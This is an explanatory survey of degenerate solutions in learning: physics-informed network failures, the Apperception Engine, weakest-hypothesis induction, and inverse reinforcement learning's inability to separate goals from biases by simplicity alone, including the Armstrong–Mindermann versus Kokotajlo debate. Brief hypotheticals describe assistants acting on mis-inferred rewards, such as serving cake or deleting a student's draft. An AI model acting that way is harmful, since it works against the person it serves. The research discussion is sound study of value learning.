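Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, measured the residual at 10,000 points not used in training. In failed runs, the residual fell at the training points but stayed large at these new points, as happens when a classifier memorises its examples. Higher precision did not prevent this, since a 64-bit network that could solve a wave equation with 10,201 sampled points failed when it had only 144.

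Their remedy also penalises how quickly the residual changes around each sampled point:

$$\text{residual}^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \nabla\,\text{residual} \rVert^2$$

This prevents the network from satisfying the equation only at isolated points. Combined with 64-bit arithmetic, it reduced the error on the convection equation to about 0.0005 per cent using 800 points. With 10,403 points, the published errors were 0.7 per cent for 64-bit arithmetic alone and 2 per cent for Xu and colleagues' network. On the wave equation, the error was 0.04 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for 64-bit arithmetic alone.

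An ordinary penalty on large weights also removed the false solution, though more slowly. Such a penalty normally favours simpler functions, so this result counts against blaming simplicity alone. Although zero is very simple, the false solution was a sine wave that abruptly drops to zero, which is not a simple function.

Overfitting can't explain every failure, however. Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, sampled 1,024 new points at random in every round of training, so their networks had no fixed set to memorise. They still often settled on a constant. One of their examples is a simple model of population dynamics:

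$$x' = x - x^3$$

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, 1 or −1, so a system that starts at one of these fixed points stays there. If x starts at 0.1, the true solution rises to 1. A network can instead output a curve that falls gradually to 0 and stays there. The curve's average squared residual can be as low as about 2 × 0.1²/T, where T is the length of the simulation. For T = 15, that is only 0.0013.

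The estimate also shows why the problem gets worse with longer simulations and starting points closer to zero. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues found in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (2022) that under these conditions the false solution can even score better than the desired one. This can happen because a trained network only approximates the true curve, so it has some residual too.

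Babic and colleagues penalise a network for resting at an unstable fixed point, which the system would leave after a slight push. In the population example, the slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x². It is 1 at x = 0, so small deviations grow, and −2 at x = ±1, so they shrink. The penalty therefore applies at 0 but not at ±1, and it fades out during the first half of training.

With the penalty, the success rate on this example rose from at most 10 per cent to 100 per cent in every setting tested. In tests from random starting points, it rose from 30 to 70 per cent for one oscillator and from 0 to 100 per cent for another. But in a predator–prey model, the penalised networks always failed from one of the starting points. The method also assumes that the true solution leaves the unstable point, because if the system starts exactly there, the constant answer is correct.

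Other remedies change the starting weights or the measure of error. Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *LIGO-PINN*, argue that the starting weights help cause these failures, and their method learns suitable ones. *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer* (2025) describes a failure in methods that check the error only against a set of test functions. If training can adjust these functions as well as the solution, it can produce functions that don't detect the error.

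Suppose the true solution is sin πx on the interval from 0 to 1, and the network can only produce a·sin(nπx). If it chooses n = 2, the test function sin 2πx is orthogonal to the true solution, so a = 0 passes the test. Fixing the test functions in advance prevents this.

### Theories that have to hang together

The Apperception Engine, which Richard Evans and colleagues described in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021), learns rules from a sequence of sensor readings. It looks for a short theory that consists of objects, their initial state, rules for how they change and constraints on what can be true together. The theory must reproduce the readings and also meet four unity conditions, which Evans and colleagues based on Immanuel Kant's account of experience:

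- **Spatial unity:** a chain of relations connects all the objects at every moment. This excludes a theory that treats each sensor as a separate world.
- **Conceptual unity:** every concept appears in a constraint that relates it to others, such as "a cell is either on or off". This excludes labels with no connection to anything else.
- **Static unity:** every state satisfies all the constraints. This excludes a cell that is on and off at once.
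- **Temporal unity:** rules determine how each state leads to the next. This excludes a list of unrelated snapshots.

A theory could still work like a lookup table if it had a hidden clock and a separate rule for each tick. It would meet the temporal condition, but its length would grow with the sequence, so the preference for short theories would count against it. The conditions and the preference for short theories therefore exclude different trivial theories.

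Evans and colleagues tested the engine on simple grids of changing cells, rhythms and tunes, hidden objects, combined signals from different senses, and sequence puzzles from intelligence tests. It did better than the neural networks they compared it with and performed at human level on the sequence puzzles. It learned from very little data, but its designers had to supply a symbolic language suited to such problems.

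### Weakness instead of brevity

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) proposes choosing the least specific, or weakest, hypothesis that is sufficient for the known cases. The weakness of a hypothesis is the number of possible statements that include everything it asserts. In one example, the shortest sufficient hypothesis makes one assertion, and two of the six possible statements include it. The weakest makes two assertions, and four of the six statements include both.

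A sufficient hypothesis must permit the right answers in the known cases and no wrong ones, which excludes the hypothesis that permits everything. A preference for weaker, or less specific, hypotheses also counts against Lewis's "everything is F", which is short but as specific as a theory can be.

Bennett argues that weakness is the best guide if all tasks are equally likely. In his proof, the probability that a hypothesis generalises is

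$$\frac{2^{w}}{2^{m}}$$

where m is the number of possible decisions outside the known cases and w is the number of these that the hypothesis permits. Each extra permitted decision doubles the probability.

The proof counts a hypothesis as successful if it permits all the right answers to a new case, but Bennett's definition also requires it to permit no wrong ones. Suppose a new case has four possible answers, any of which may be right or wrong, so there are 16 possible sets of right answers. A hypothesis that permits three answers succeeds for 8 of these sets by the proof's count, and one that permits a single answer succeeds for 2, but under Bennett's definition each succeeds for only one. Weakness then gives no advantage if all tasks are equally likely, so the argument for it depends on the experiments.

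Bennett tested the proposal on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had 16 eight-bit strings, with four bits for the input and four for the output. A program saw some of the strings and had to recover a missing bit in all 16. The table shows how often it got all 16 right.

| Operation | Strings seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
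| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that the weakest hypothesis generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest one. Both ends of that range come from the runs with six strings. The factor of 5 is a ratio of two very low rates, and the factor of 1.1 is well within the margin of error. With 10 or 14 strings, the weakest hypothesis generalised at 2 to 2.8 times the rate of the shortest, which is better evidence of a real advantage.

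The test is too small to show that weakness is better in general. With only 16 strings, a list of cases can be about as short as a rule, as with the four sums on a two-hour clock. Bennett also measured length in a language of logical statements about individual bits, where addition has no short name. In a language that includes addition, the shortest hypothesis might have been the correct rule. A stronger test would use problems with many more cases and compare several languages.

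Bennett suggests that the Apperception Engine generalises well because its rules apply to all objects of a kind, which he says makes its theories weak. He did not test this, and general rules are not always weak. His example of a simple statement that isn't weak, "all things are blue crabs", is also general.

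## Why can "the agent wants exactly what it did" be the simplest account of behaviour?

A program that searches for a conserved quantity can return a constant, because a constant never changes. A search for the quantity that an agent maximises has the same trivial answer. If every outcome has the same value, every action achieves the maximum, so a constant fits any behaviour. Computer scientists and economists each found a way to exclude this answer, but their methods assume that the agent makes no mistakes. When an observer has to allow for mistakes, trivial answers are much harder to exclude, and a preference for short descriptions may even favour them.

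### A reward of zero and a shopper who doesn't care

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed early methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the behaviour was optimal for some unknown reward function, and described all the reward functions that fit this assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of their paper, reports their remark that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a useful reward function has to separate desired policies from undesired ones, which a reward of zero everywhere can't do.

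Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, under which the agent wants nothing and no policy beats another. But if rewards can depend on actions, the observed policy also wins by a wide margin under a reward of 1 for each observed action and −1 for every other action, which describes an agent that wants to do what it did.

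Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. In Chambers and Echenique (2021), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, a utility function u fits a shopper's record if every basket of goods she would have liked better cost more than she spent:

$$u(x) > u(x^k) \;\Rightarrow\; p^k \cdot x > p^k \cdot x^k$$

Here xᵏ is the basket she bought on occasion k, pᵏ lists the prices at the time, and x is any other basket. If u is constant, no basket is better than any other, so every possible record satisfies the condition. Chambers and Echenique conclude that economists have to assume some structure for u before they can learn anything from the data.

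The usual assumption is local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any basket there is another that the shopper would prefer. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and oranges 2 dollars in the first week, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges for 10 dollars. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges, again for 10 dollars. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only 8 dollars.

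A constant utility function fits these purchases, but no locally non-satiated one does. In the first week, she could have afforded something slightly better than the second basket but chose the first basket, so she must like the first more than the second. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week shows that she likes the second more than the first, which is a contradiction.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions of this kind are the only obstacle. As *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) states his theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

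- Some locally non-satiated utility function fits the purchases.
- The purchases contain no cycle of preferences like the one above.
- Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good fits the purchases.

The theorem makes the theory of rational choice testable only if we assume non-satiation. The purchases give no reason to prefer this assumption to indifference, because indifference fits all of them. The assumption is reasonable for shoppers with limited money, but there is no equally obvious one for a person playing chess or choosing a career. The theorem also doesn't allow for mistakes, such as a shopper misreading the prices.

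### Utility functions over whole histories

A trivial utility function need not be constant. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, describes one that fits any policy. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximises U.

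Shah was responding to the argument that a highly intelligent system must pursue goals. The argument relies on theorems showing that if an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, some other strategy beats the one it follows. But if every policy maximises some utility function, the theorems do not by themselves exclude any policy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that a utility function can simply rank whatever the agent did above every alternative. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches.

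The construction works even for choices that look inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit she prefers. Starting with an apple, she pays to swap it for a cherry, then for a banana, then for an apple, so she has an apple again but three cents less. No utility function over fruit fits these trades, but a utility function over histories can assign its highest value to this sequence of trades.

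In practice, training and natural selection tend to eliminate agents that waste resources like this. This selection, rather than the fact that some utility function fits their behaviour, gives us a reason to expect capable agents to care about outcomes.

A simplicity prior doesn't necessarily rule out Shah's utility function. If an agent plays perfect chess, "win the game" is far shorter than a list of the right move in every position, but the utility function can replace the list with the shortest program that generates the moves. If that program works out how to win, the utility function is only slightly longer than the real explanation.

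### Planners, rewards and five accounts of a meal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann developed this idea into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number from −1 to 1, and a policy π picks one action for each state. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if

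$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so the observer can predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching.

Even so, every reward function remains possible. A planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives forms a compatible pair with every R. This ambiguity is worse than the ones already known in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as adding a constant to all the rewards, which doesn't change which policy is best. Others disappear when we watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. More observation doesn't help here because the agent may be irrational in any environment.

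In probabilistic terms, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

We can't calculate this without the prior P(p), which specifies how likely each kind of rationality or bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

Suppose a woman eats one meal a day in company and one alone. She can choose salad or cake each time, and she always chooses salad in company and cake when alone. Her friends think that she wants to eat healthily but can't resist cake when nobody is watching. The table compares this account, which is the intended one, with four other pairs. Rewards appear in the order salad, cake, and the last column shows what an assistant that maximised the inferred reward would serve her.

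| Account | Planner | Reward in company | Reward alone | Assistant serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Salad in company, cake alone, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | anything |
| Greedy | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | salad in company, cake alone |
| Double negative | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | cake in company, salad alone |
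| Intended | Highest reward in company, always cake alone | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | salad at both meals |
| Reversed | Lowest reward in company, always cake alone | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | cake at both meals |

All five accounts predict the same meals. The first three are degenerate: she wants nothing, she wants to do exactly what she does, or she always chooses what she hates most. The reversed account negates both parts of the intended one, so she always wants cake but denies herself in company. People also explain each other's behaviour in this way.

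### How much a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures the harm of acting on the wrong account. If an assistant follows a policy π and the true reward function is R, its regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of π:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^* - V_R^\pi$$

Now compare R with its negative, −R. Changing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best one, so the two regrets add up to a fixed amount:

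$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under R, so at least one of the two regrets on the left must be at least half of it. If we choose R to maximise the right-hand side, we get the half-maximal regret bound. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

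With two meals a day, the greatest possible regret is 4, because the worst menu could earn −2 when the best earns 2. The bound guarantees that every menu risks a regret of at least 2. In this example every menu risks the full 4, because the true reward function might give −1 to each dish served and 1 to each alternative. If the friends are right about the woman, an assistant that believes the reversed account will serve her two slices of cake a day and have a regret of 4.

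Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017 for agents that receive corrupted reward signals. The bound assumes nothing about the planner, so it's not surprising that the worst case is bad. Results like this usually no longer hold once we add a preference for simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this preference isn't enough when the hypotheses are about goals.

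### Why the degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest

The proof uses a few operations that are short to write in any ordinary programming language. One applies a planner to a reward function to produce a policy. Others turn a policy into a planner that always returns that policy, or into a reward function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise. Pairing a reward function with the greedy planner also takes little code, because that planner is little more than a loop that compares each action with the best one so far.

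Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into each of the three degenerate pairs, and another operation turns it into its own reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these four transformations lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than c bits. This excludes contrived languages, such as one that gives the intended pair a one-digit name.

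Let (p\*, R\*) be the compatible pair with the shortest description of all. Applying p\* to R\* produces the policy π. Turning π into a planner that ignores its input, and adding a reward of zero, produces the indifferent pair. Therefore

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p^*, R^*) + c$$

where p_π is the indifferent planner. The same argument works for the greedy pair and the double negative. No compatible pair is shorter than (p\*, R\*), so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

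The result for the reversed pair is even more direct. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds at most c bits. Doing it again restores the original pair, so the limit also applies in the other direction:

$$|K(-p, -R) - K(p, R)| \le c$$

These proofs hold for any agent, human or not. They place degenerate pairs within c bits of the minimum, but if c were 20, a degenerate pair could still start out about a million times less probable than the shortest pair. Degenerate pairs are clearly more probable than the intended pair only if the intended pair is much more than c bits longer than the shortest one.

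A reviewer of the version of the paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 raised this point. The submission assumed that describing a person's biases as well as her policy would take more than 5C extra bits, with C a constant that might be large. The reviewer asked for an upper limit on C and called the assumption strong, though the reply to the review made it seem convincing. The full paper still gives no number for the constant, c. It calls a language reasonable if c seems intuitively low, and it conjectures that the intended pair is longer.

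### Counting running time as well

A prior that also penalises running time might reject the greedy pair. To find the best action, the greedy planner has to check the reward for each one, and each check runs the whole policy again.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two penalties on running time in an appendix. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, while the stricter KT adds the running time itself. Neither removes the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the reward and so takes about as long to run as the policy alone. Kt barely penalises the greedy pair either. With 1,000 possible actions, running the policy 1,000 times adds only about 10 bits.

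Under KT, the repetition would add a lot of complexity, but the planner can avoid it if it can read the program that computes the reward. The planner checks whether this program has the form "give 1 for following π". If so, it runs π once and takes the action π picks. Otherwise, it works through the actions as before. It still computes the same function as the greedy planner. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and it doesn't work if the planner has access only to the rewards.

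Limiting the complexity of only one part also fails, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but not mixtures of them. In the example, the planner could always choose salad in company and act greedily when alone, and the reward function could reward only eating cake alone. This splits the description of the woman's behaviour between the two parts but reveals nothing more about what she wants.

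### Is the intended pair really longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the remaining step, which is that the intended pair, the one people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's goals and failings, is much more complex than the simplest pair.

The first reason is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, a bias known as anchoring. A full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair determines her regret in every state, so it contains a lot of numerical detail about her mistakes. The degenerate pairs contain almost none of this detail, because the indifferent and greedy pairs imply that she never has any regret, and the double negative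 implies the same regret at every step.

Their second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions affects what people say they value. An account of someone's goals therefore seems to contain information about the judge that isn't in the policy.

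People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. The economic theory of revealed preference is the most explicit attempt, but it assumes that people are rational, so it treats a failure to reach a goal as evidence that the person didn't want to reach it.

### The comparison with physics

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments don't establish the conjecture. He accepted that the degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest, but pointed out that this is compatible with his "Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis", which says that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy. In that case, the shortest description of the indifferent planner would contain the intended planner and reward function. It would therefore be slightly longer than the intended pair, and a search for the shortest pair would find the intended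 one first.

Kokotajlo answered all three arguments. Human irrationality may be complicated, but human behaviour is too, so the complexity of irrationality doesn't show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest program for that behaviour. The pair contains more information than the policy, but that doesn't make it longer, because every method of generating something specifies more than the result. The long failure to find a simple method is no more decisive than physicists' failure to complete their theory.

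His broader objection was that the argument proves too much. Suppose physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce the whole history of events E, so that

$$L(C) = E$$

There are degenerate pairs here too. The initial conditions can be empty while the laws specify that E happens, or the initial conditions can be E itself while the laws do nothing. Both pairs can use the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the shortest pair. If this were enough to show that Occam's razor can't find human goals, it would also show that it can't find the laws of physics. Kokotajlo suspected that simplicity alone isn't sufficient, but thought the paper hadn't shown it. He did not claim that his own hypothesis was true.

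The disagreement about information becomes clearer with the symmetry of information, the same identity that explains why so many hypotheses tie under ideal MDL. A pair produces its policy at almost no extra cost, so, apart from logarithmic terms,

$$K(p, R) \approx K(\pi) + K(p, R \mid \pi)$$

The last term is the length of the shortest program that computes the pair from the complete policy. The conjecture is true if this term is large, and Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires it to be small.

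Kokotajlo is therefore right that describing what would happen under other conditions needn't add length. If some laws and initial conditions are the shortest program for E, a program could recover them from E by exhaustive search, which takes only a few extra instructions. But information about the judge that can't be computed from the policy does add length. If the intended pair contains 10,000 bits of such information, it is about 10,000 bits longer than the minimum, and a learner using a simplicity prior will almost certainly not choose it.

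The evidence about human judgement doesn't show how large the term is. If a short program could compute 1,000 competing assessments from the policy, choosing one would add only 10 bits. The complete policy also includes how the person would answer any question about her own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann object that her answers vary with her history and with how someone presents the issue, but specifying one way of asking might not take many bits. The logarithmic terms for a billion-bit policy can be 30 bits or more, so the formula can't show which account is simpler when the difference is that small.

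### Near copies and the minus sign

In the discussion that followed, Armstrong agreed that the result about degenerate pairs has much stronger formal support than the claim about the intended pair. He defended the second claim by comparing compressed files. The intended pair determines both the policy and a complicated set of facts about biases, so a compressed file containing both should be larger than one containing only the policy. Kokotajlo replied that this argument is circular, because the facts about biases might follow from the policy in some simple way. Armstrong accepted the possibility, but said that someone would have to find a simple derivation, and that the failure to find one counts as evidence against it.

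Two bits of information are enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, so Armstrong worried more about the near copies that would take their place. If we forbid a reward of zero, for example, the reward function can give 0.001 for salad while the planner still ignores it. Each new rule excludes some copies but leaves others, and he expected that by the time we had excluded them all, we would have written out the intended pair by hand.

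Using what people say as evidence doesn't remove the difficulty. One commenter suggested that a compatible pair should also fit statements such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now". Armstrong replied that a statement is more behaviour, and that we need further assumptions to decide whether it's true. If the woman says she wishes she ate less cake, the indifferent planner can produce that sentence just as it produces her choice of meals.

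His other answer was that simplicity can't separate the intended pair from its reversal. Kokotajlo objected that this would be a problem for Occam's razor everywhere, because we can add a pair of cancelling changes to any theory. Normally the razor favours the original theory because the altered one contains the original plus the changes, so it's longer.

This defence is weaker for planners. A program that picks the lowest reward isn't a modified version of one that picks the highest, and in most languages the two have the same length. The intended and reversed accounts of the woman's meals differ only in the signs of the rewards and in whether the planner looks for the highest or lowest reward in company, so which account is shorter could depend on details of the programming language. In physics, a theory with two cancelling minus signs is harmless because it makes the same predictions as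 the original, but an assistant that adopts the reversed reward function will work against the person it is supposed to help.

The sign problem therefore remains even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is nearly true. The intended pair and its reversal might be the two shortest accounts, differing in length by only a few bits.

### Predicting and asking "what if?"

In the same discussion, Shah argued that we don't need to divide behaviour into a planner and a reward function if we only want to predict it, because any compatible pair gives the right predictions. The same is true of laws and initial conditions. The division matters when we ask what would happen if one part were different.

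Kokotajlo gave an example from physics. Suppose we adopt the pair in which the initial conditions are empty and the laws state that E happens, and then ask whether anyone would have launched a nuclear weapon if someone had posted the launch codes on the Internet. These laws produce E whatever the initial conditions are, so they imply that posting the codes would have changed nothing. Shah agreed that a search based only on simplicity and accuracy would probably fail to find laws we could use to answer such questions.

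Helping someone is closer to the second use. An assistant that only imitated the woman could work with any of the five accounts. To do better than she does, it has to keep her reward function and replace her planner with a better one, so it needs to know which parts of her behaviour come from each. Armstrong made a similar distinction when he said that physicists mainly face the equivalent of working out the policy. He argued that they could solve that problem with unlimited data and computing power, but that an observer of human behaviour would still have to choose between the pairs of planner and reward function.

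Physicists also have more evidence about how to make the division. The same laws apply at every moment, so a record of events contains many examples of how one state leads to the next, and an experimenter can test the laws by setting up new starting conditions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a planner receives one reward function and produces one policy, and nobody can give the same person a different set of goals to see what she does.

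Shah also doubted that people have such a clear division. He thought that if laws can be separated from initial conditions, it is because the world really does follow simple rules that don't depend on how it started. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Kokotajlo likewise expected that the shortest program for a person's behaviour would have many components, and that people would have to debate which to count as goals.

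The exchange leaves the main claims in different positions:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner | Proved and not in dispute |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages, but nobody has measured c |
| The reversed pair is within c bits of the intended pair | Proved under the same condition |
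| The intended pair is much longer than the shortest pair | Conjecture, plausible but without a proof |
| The intended pair is the shortest way to generate the policy | Possible, but Kokotajlo himself doubts it |
| The argument would equally defeat the search for physical laws | True of "what if?" questions if simplicity is the only guide, but not of prediction |

Kokotajlo also gave an everyday case in which simplicity does seem to reveal what someone wants. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives publicly and chooses ineffective charities. He may want to help and have a series of unusual biases, or he may just want to look generous. Many people would accept the second explanation because it is shorter, but the comparison assumes that he is fairly good at getting what he wants. Without that assumption, "he does exactly this, whatever he wants" fits his donations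 just as well, and simplicity gives no clear reason to reject it.

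## What extra assumptions make it possible to infer goals?

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* points out that its impossibility result applies to human observers as well as machines. People must therefore share some assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from watching behaviour. Researchers have tried several such assumptions in programs that infer goals, starting with assumptions about the planner.

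### Assuming noisy rationality

Most programs assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s, the usual formula is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The agent acts at random when β is zero and almost always takes the best action when β is very large. The program looks for the reward function that makes the observed actions most probable. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed, justifies a formula of this kind by choosing the most random policy that matches the agent's observed behavior on certain features, such as how often it reaches each place.

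With a positive β, the formula rules out planners that ignore the reward or seek the lowest one. But it allows only for occasional mistakes, not regular ones. If β is 2 and one of two actions is worse by 1, the agent would choose the worse action 12 per cent of the time. The chance of choosing it ten times in a row is about one in 1.7 billion, so if the agent does this, the program will infer that the agent prefers that action.

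*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example of a regular mistake. A woman gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, 30 from the benefits afterwards, and 0 for going home. She discounts the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward that is t steps away by 1 + t. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. If she never foresees this change of mind, she will keep buying memberships that she doesn't use.

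Suppose a program assumes noisy rationality and exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, so preferences don't change as time passes. Because she usually goes home instead of exercising, the program infers that exercise and its benefits have a negative total value for her. The membership would then be useless to her, so the only remaining reason to buy it is that she enjoys paying, and an assistant that accepted this conclusion would buy her more memberships.

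Correcting for the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A program that attributes all irrational behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

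A person's bias can even help an observer infer her goals, if the observer knows what the bias is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, regardless of which is larger, so the observer can't tell from her path which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows her preference.

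However, nobody has a complete list of human biases. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fully accurate model of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. They cite experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

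### Watching the agent in different environments

Even when the observer knows the planner, a single environment usually leaves several reward functions possible. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) assumes that the agent is perfectly rational and lets the observer design the environments. It proves that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

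So few environments are enough because each choice the agent makes can halve the range of possible rewards for a state. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the observer already knows the agent's best and worst states. In every other state, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 1/2 and to the worst state otherwise. If it stays, that state's reward is at least 1/2. The next environment changes the probability to 3/4 if the agent stayed or 1/4 if it gambled, and so on. Every state can have its own gamble in the same environment, so ten environments determine all the rewards to within about a thousandth.

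A constant reward fits any behaviour, so Amin and Singh require a correct answer only for agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

Observers can rarely design the world to suit their questions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough if the agent is noisily rational and the observer knows how noisy it is. They first describe what one environment leaves open. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the following reward fits the observed policy π:

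$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here λ is the amount of noise, γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each step of delay, and T gives the probability of each next state. The function v gives the value the agent expects from each state onwards. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is λ log π(a|s), so the actions the agent takes most often in each state have the highest reward. This reward is a noisy version of wanting to do exactly what the agent did, and assuming noisy rationality does not rule it out.

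Observing choices in a second environment or under a second discount rate can rule out reward functions that fit the first set of choices. Suppose a student chooses between studying and idling. Let r be how much she enjoys studying and d the value of a diploma one step later, with idling worth 0 and λ equal to 1. The natural logarithm of her odds of studying is then r + γd, where γ is her discount rate. If γ is 0.5 and she studies 73 per cent of the time, this sum is 1. She may enjoy studying and not care about the diploma (r = 1, d = 0), or care only about the diploma (r = 0, d = 2). If another student with the same rewards but a γ of 0.9 studies 86 per cent of the time, her sum is 1.8, and only r = 0 and d = 2 fit both students.

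The answer depends on knowing the planner. If the second student is less noisy, with a λ of 0.56, then r = 1 and d = 0 also fit both students. If the planner could be anything, including one that ignores the rewards, no number of environments would help.

Comparing environments gives a partial check on the assumed planner. Cao and colleagues proved that, when the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant. If none fits, the observer has assumed the wrong planner or wrongly assumed that the rewards were the same. But the students show that a wrong planner can pass this check. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the idea of comparing experts who share a reward function but face different conditions.

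Knowing the correct planner may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate proved that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally does not reveal enough about its rewards to identify the best policy. An observer who knew the gym member's discounting rule could still give her the wrong advice.

### Learning the planner from examples

A program can try to learn the planner instead of assuming a particular bias. Shah and colleagues tested this in 2019 with simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were 12 kinds of agent. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or were too confident or too cautious about the effects of their moves. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their moves with some randomness.

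A neural network served as the planner. One method trained the network on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 new cases. Another method worked without any known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the agents' behaviour.

The table gives two measures, both in per cent. One is the share of the possible reward that an assistant would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 kinds of agent. The other is how often the program correctly predicted the moves of a perfectly rational agent after the walls had changed.

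| Assumption | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67.0 | 61.3 |
| The agent is noisily rational | 79.7 | 59.8 |
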